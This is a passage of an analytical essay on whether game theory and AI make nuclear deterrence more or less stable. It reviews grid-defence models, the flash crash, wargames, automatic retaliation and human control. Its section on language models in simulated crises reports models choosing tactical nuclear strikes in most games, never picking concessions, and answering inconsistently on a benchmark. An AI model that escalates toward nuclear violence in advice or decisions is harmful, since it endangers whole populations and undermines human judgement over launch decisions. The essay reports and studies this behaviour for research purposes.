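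Defenders can use game theory too, and Lindelauf writes that such models can compute the best defence "in near real-time". His example is a model he helped develop. Shakarian, Lei and Lindelauf (2014), in *Power Grid Defense Against Malicious Cascading Failure*, tested it on data from an Italian high-voltage grid with 361 lines and 310 nodes, which are places that produce, pass on or consume power. The attacker disables a few nodes and the defender protects a few. When a node goes down, the power takes other routes, and any line pushed past its capacity also fails, which can overload more lines. The attacker's payoff is the number of consuming nodes cut off from every producer.

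There are far too many possible plans to list, so the program starts with a short list for each side and solves that smaller game. It then finds each side's best reply to the other's mixed strategy, adds these replies to the lists and solves the game again. It repeats this until it finds no new replies. Finding the best reply is so hard in most cases that the team used a quick approximate method, which does not guarantee the best possible defence.

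The team compared this defence with the simple rule of protecting the nodes that carry the most traffic. The two did about equally well against an attacker using a mixed strategy, but the simple rule left 15.6 more nodes disconnected on average against an attacker who knew the rule and responded to it. Game theory would predict this, although the team reports only *p* ≤ 0.29 for the comparison, far from the usual threshold of 0.05. Extra resources helped the attacker more than the defender. The damage tripled as the attacker went from one target to six while the defender could protect only one node. Extra protection improved the defender's result by a factor of only 1.7 when the attacker had one target.

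The longest run took 12 days on a single processor core, and Shakarian and colleagues expected that larger networks would generally take too long to compute. The paper doesn't support the claim of near real-time defence, although computers and algorithms have improved since 2014. The game is also zero-sum, which fits a power cut better than an attack on nuclear command and control.

### Do military algorithms embody game theory?

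Lindelauf's argument depends on military algorithms having game theory built into them. He calls game and decision theory "an integral element of artificial intelligence". One of his examples is the support vector machine, a program that sorts items into two classes by finding the boundary with the widest gap on either side. Mathematicians can describe this as a game in which one player draws the boundary and the other picks the cases that are hardest to classify. But the second player is only a mathematical device and doesn't represent a foreign government with its own interests, so describing an algorithm as a game doesn't show that it is good at dealing with real opponents.

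Many warning and sorting programs are closer to decision theory, which deals with a single decision maker. If the designers of an alarm program count a missed attack as 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the program should raise the alarm whenever the probability of an attack is above 1/101, or about 1%. If they count it as only 10 times as bad, the threshold rises to 1/11, or about 9%. The program applies whatever weights the designers enter, even badly chosen ones. Lindelauf hopes that formal methods will relieve people of their biases, but designers can reintroduce the same biases when they choose the weights.

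An enemy's payoffs are even harder to get right. Zatsepina's *Waltzing into uncertainty* uses the case of Russia to examine how nuclear powers understand deterrence differently. Even a program that was very good at solving games would solve the wrong one if it modeled Russia with American assumptions.

Language models fit the premise even less well. Developers first train them to predict text, then train them further, with much of that training based on human ratings or on whether answers are correct. Developers don't build them to search for equilibria. A current model can easily solve the smuggling game if asked, but this doesn't mean its advice about a crisis comes from such a calculation.

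The public evidence on nuclear command and control is mostly American, and suggests that game theory plays little part so far. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that bringing AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continued, for example on the cyber security of nuclear command systems. But the department was concentrating its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI for intelligence and planning in its recent operations in Iran.

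AI comes closest to nuclear decisions in early warning, where the tasks involve pattern recognition. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that American systems already detect and track possible missile launches semi-automatically, and people interpret the results. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi also describes proposals to compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, and to look for unusual readings that point to a faulty sensor.

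The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) also asked for software that merges satellite images, radar, video and intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats, in a call for proposals titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, with a deadline of 24 September 2026. New data should reach the display within five seconds, ideally two. The software must show a confidence level and the sources of its information. Its output would go to human operators and also directly to automated command systems, though the call does not mention nuclear command. DIU lists machine learning, computer vision and predictive analytics among the techniques for combining the data, but not game theory.

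Lindelauf's forecast about targeting has held up better. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported on software agents that would do work much like what Lindelauf had in mind, but there is no public evidence that anyone uses them for nuclear targeting. Nuclear states keep most of this secret, so the lack of evidence is only weak evidence that nobody does.

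There is still a good case for using game theory in these projects. A filter trained on past launches works best if future launches resemble them, and an enemy who knows how the filter works has a strong incentive to make its launches look different. Designers who want a warning system to withstand such an enemy will have to model the enemy's behavior deliberately, because training on old data won't do that.

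## Would automated decisions make nuclear deterrence more or less stable?

Lindelauf writes that AI and autonomous systems could "dramatically affect nuclear deterrence and escalation". Machines decide quickly and reason in ways people find unfamiliar, and many countries want to use them despite having little experience with them. He doesn't estimate the size of the effect or say whether it would be good or bad overall.

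The effect on stability depends on what a state automates. A machine that orders retaliation can make a threat more credible, but it lowers the risk of war only if it almost never launches by mistake, and nobody could prove that in advance. Software that advises people could make deterrence more or less stable, and the experiments so far are too small or too artificial to show which.

### Speed and the flash crash

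Lindelauf gives the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as an example of fast machines going wrong. American share prices plunged and then mostly recovered, all within about half an hour. He writes that trading programs which made decisions in fractions of a second contributed to the crash.

He cites *The Flash Crash* (2017), in which Andrei Kirilenko and three colleagues found that a large automated selling program had put heavy pressure on the market for share-index futures. The high-frequency traders did not start the crash, and they kept trading much as they had on the previous days. The crash therefore did not require any of them to malfunction. This makes the analogy more worrying for nuclear strategy, because testing each side's software separately might not reveal what happens when the two interact.

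But the market had protections that a nuclear crisis lacks. The futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled many of the strangest trades, whereas a nuclear explosion cannot be undone. The analogy fits the early part of a crisis best, when automated sensors, cyber defences and drones might react to each other many times before anyone considers a launch.

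Suppose two automated forces each answer the other's last move with one 1.2 times as strong. After ten responses, the latest move is about six times as strong as the first. If each response is only 0.8 times as strong as the move before it, the tenth is about a tenth as strong as the first move. Speed doesn't change these results, but it determines whether a person has time to step in, since the ten responses could take ten days or ten seconds.

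### Better intelligence and faster crises

Wilner and Babb say more about how AI might change deterrence than Lindelauf, whose chapter is in the same volume, edited by Osinga and Sweijs. They think AI could help a state predict and block an enemy's next move, which they call "hyper-coercion". An enemy that expects to be blocked may not try. They mention the Chinese city of Ji'nan, where facial recognition cameras reduced jaywalking by 90%.

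A person loses little by giving up jaywalking, but Wilner and Babb recognise that a state which believes its rival can find all its launchers may build more weapons before a crisis and fire early during one.

Small improvements in detection could matter a great deal. If a state has 100 launchers and a rival can find and destroy each one with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, the chance that none survives is about 1 in 38,000. If the probability is 99%, that chance is 37%. In reality the outcomes would not be independent, because one breakthrough in detection could expose many launchers at once.

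Wilner and Babb also expect AI to favour attack over defence, and its advice to go out of date quickly as the enemy's software responds, which rewards whoever acts first. They also think it is hard to show an enemy how good one's AI is, because revealing an algorithm, unlike parading missiles, would help the enemy defeat it. Rivals may therefore misjudge each other's strength.

They call their chapter "an exercise in structured speculation". Osinga and Sweijs warned that an illusion of certainty could lead decision makers to take more risks.

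### The case for automatic retaliation

Lindelauf leaves out an argument for automation that follows from game theory. In the asymmetric deterrence game, deterrence fails when the challenger expects the defender to concede. Automatic retaliation removes the defender's option to concede, so the challenger does better to keep the status quo.

In survey experiments cited in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz found that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control.

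Automation could also give leaders more time. Leaders who fear being killed in a first strike have a reason to launch at the first warning. If retaliation would follow even after their deaths, they can wait to see whether the warning is real. The Soviet Union built a system known as the "dead hand" for this purpose, though by most accounts it left the final step to officers in a bunker.

The threat works only if the enemy knows about the system and believes that nobody will switch it off. Automation also adds little where the enemy already expects retaliation. With the payoffs used earlier for the deterrence game, an attack is worthwhile only if the challenger puts the chance of retaliation below about 9%. If the challenger already puts it at 50%, raising it to 100% changes nothing. Automation would help most with threats made on behalf of allies, but a machine would then have to judge whether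 something like a border clash counts as an attack.

The main cost is the risk of a false launch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automation cuts the yearly risk of a nuclear attack from 0.5% to 0.1%. Suppose also that a false launch would be just as bad as an attack, and that the old system never launched by mistake. Automation then lowers the total risk only if its yearly risk of a false launch is below 0.4%:

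| System | Yearly risk of attack | Yearly risk of false launch | Chance of either within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide | 0.5% | 0% | 22% |
| Automatic, more reliable | 0.1% | 0.2% | 14% |
| Automatic, less reliable | 0.1% | 0.6% | 30% |

People can also launch by mistake. If the old system had a 0.1% yearly risk of a mistaken launch, the limit for the automatic one would rise to 0.5%.

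A yearly risk of 0.4% means one false launch in 250 years on average. To show with 95% confidence that a system's risk was below that limit, engineers would have to run it for about 750 years without a false launch. They could test it much faster with simulated alarms, but the results would depend on how realistic the simulations were, and the simulations may leave out the most dangerous alarm because nobody thought of it.

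The other numbers in the calculation are just as uncertain. The physicist David Gross recently put the yearly risk of nuclear war at about 2%, up from 1%, according to Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war*. At that rate, the chance of a war within 35 years is about 50%. But this is one scientist's judgement, and there are no past nuclear wars to check it against.

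### Wargames with human players

Lindelauf's reasons for expecting a dramatic effect come from *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by the American research organisation RAND. RAND researchers ran a wargame about a future crisis involving the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea, in which both sides had many autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave their machines.

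RAND concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. Wilner and Babb cite a similar argument by the political scientist Erik Gartzke, that a side risking only machines has less to lose and so finds it harder to show resolve. This weakens the case for automation as a way to make threats credible, at least for conventional forces. The game shows that such escalation can happen, but there was no comparison game without autonomous systems, so it can't show how much they added to the risk.

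In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran the games reported in *Algorithmic Stability* as a controlled experiment. The 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, advised a fictional nuclear power whose ally was under threat from a rival. The rival escalated in each of three rounds, following moves the researchers had fixed in advance. The researchers randomly divided the players into two groups, only one of which knew how far the rival had built AI into its forces.

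The two groups did not differ significantly in how they judged the risk of nuclear escalation, but they responded differently to a wave of conventional strikes in the third round. Players who knew about the rival's AI chose limited strikes, while those who did not know retaliated harder, though still without nuclear weapons. In the first round, 60% of the uninformed group's choices were medium-strength moves that tested the rival, compared with 36% in the informed group.

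CSIS concluded that AI was as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. The experiment can't support that, because both groups faced a rival with AI, so it tested only the effect of knowing about the AI. With about 15 players in each group, it would also often miss any difference smaller than about one standard deviation, which is a large effect. The players also had time to talk, so the games left out speed, the problem that worries Lindelauf most.

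The result supports Wilner and Babb's point about misjudging an enemy's AI. It also suggests a use for arms control, since rivals might fight more cautiously if they told each other where they use AI.

### Language models in simulated crises

More recent experiments made AI the decision maker. Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more violent one, to represent an accident.

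At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because an accident pushed GPT-5.2's choice up to that level. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

Credible threats did not reliably prevent escalation either. When Claude played against itself, each side rated the other's threats as highly credible, yet the game went nuclear on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all of its games with a deadline, but in only 17% of those without one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, however, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

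The games had winners and losers, and no real city was at stake. Some prompts told the model that its opportunity might not come again. A model that plays to win under such instructions may behave differently when it advises a government. The percentages are also rough because there were only 21 games.

A much larger study found less use of nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which chose nuclear use most often, did so 1.9% of the time.

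The gap between 1.9% and 95% is smaller than it looks, because the first is a rate per answer and the second is a rate per game. Payne's games had about 31 decisions each. If each decision had an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include at least one nuclear strike. The rest of the gap could come from differences in the models or scenarios, or from the way each move in a game provokes the next. A low rate of nuclear use on single questions is therefore weak evidence that a model would be safe in a long crisis.

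Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. When they asked the same escalation question five times, changing only the order of the options, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose nuclear options more often when the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and mentioning a nuclear strike. In earlier work they cite, one team found that rerunning a crisis simulation changed a model's decisions, and another researcher found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English.

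These results count against one version of Lindelauf's hope that formal methods will protect decisions from human bias. A language model may be inconsistent or leave its assumptions unstated, and it can have biases like those of people. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 repeatedly predicted that its opponents would be more restrained than they were.

But neither study tested the kind of software Lindelauf had in mind. A program that solves an explicitly defined game can give the same answer every time, and an analyst can inspect the game's payoffs.

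### Does deterrence theory still apply?

James Johnson reaches the opposite conclusion to Lindelauf. In *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, he argues that existing theories of deterrence no longer apply once machines take part. Deterrence requires rational players, a threat the enemy believes, and a message the enemy understands. Johnson expects machines to disrupt all three, and tentatively concludes that more automation with less human decision-making would make inadvertent escalation more likely. He admits the debate is largely speculative.

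Lindelauf's account of the dangers is more convincing than his claim about theory. He attributes failures of deterrence to hidden information, doubtful commitments and fear of a first strike, all of which game theorists have modelled for decades. Machines may change the numbers in those models, and make them harder to estimate, without making the models useless. But the language models in these experiments did not behave like the theory's players, which also weakens his argument.

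Zatsepina raises the possibility that software working as designed could still misinterpret Russian deterrence. The Russian term usually translated as deterrence, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". It covers early, active measures as well as threats, and Russian doctrine is meant to leave an enemy unsure when and how Russia would respond. Software that did not allow for this could mistake a move intended to restrain an enemy for preparation for an attack.

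Zatsepina considers the argument that AI could also calm crises, for example by detecting threats more accurately or helping leaders understand a rival's red lines. She replies that this would require transparent algorithms, agreed rules and mutual trust, which nuclear rivals lack. Shared systems would require these, but a state that reduces its own false alarms makes a mistaken launch less likely even if its rivals don't trust it. Her argument is conceptual, and she makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions.

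### Human control of nuclear weapons

In his chapter, Lindelauf takes no position on whether a person should always make the decision to launch. He has since worked on responsible military AI, though not specifically on nuclear weapons. He ran a workshop at the first international summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague in 2023, and HCSS lists him as an expert for the global commission that grew out of the summit.

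That year he and three colleagues, including Herwin Meerveld, published *The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military*. They argued that the debate focused too much on autonomous weapons, and that the armed forces should weigh the strengths and weaknesses of people and machines at every step of a decision. The paper continues the 2020 chapter's concern with human error but gives human judgement a clearer role.

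In a speech at the Vatican in August 2026, the Dutch state secretary for defence called it "unacceptable" to entrust life-or-death decisions to machines without proper human control. The speech was about military AI in general and did not mention nuclear weapons. The Netherlands has no nuclear weapons of its own, but Dutch pilots train to deliver American ones under NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements.

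The United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan have all said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. Israel and North Korea are the only nuclear-armed states that have not. At the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in 2024, about sixty countries endorsed a document that also called for human control over nuclear use, but China did not.

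These promises don't settle how far AI may help with early warning, surveillance and advice, and Zatsepina reports that the five oldest nuclear powers disagree about this. A leader could keep the sole power to launch and still depend on software for all information about an attack.

In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false, partly because it showed only five missiles and he expected a real attack to involve many more. A check like this works only if the person has time, other information and the confidence to overrule the machine. If one serious false alarm a year reached an officer in his position, the officer would have to reject more than 249 out of every 250 to stay below the 0.4% limit in the earlier example.
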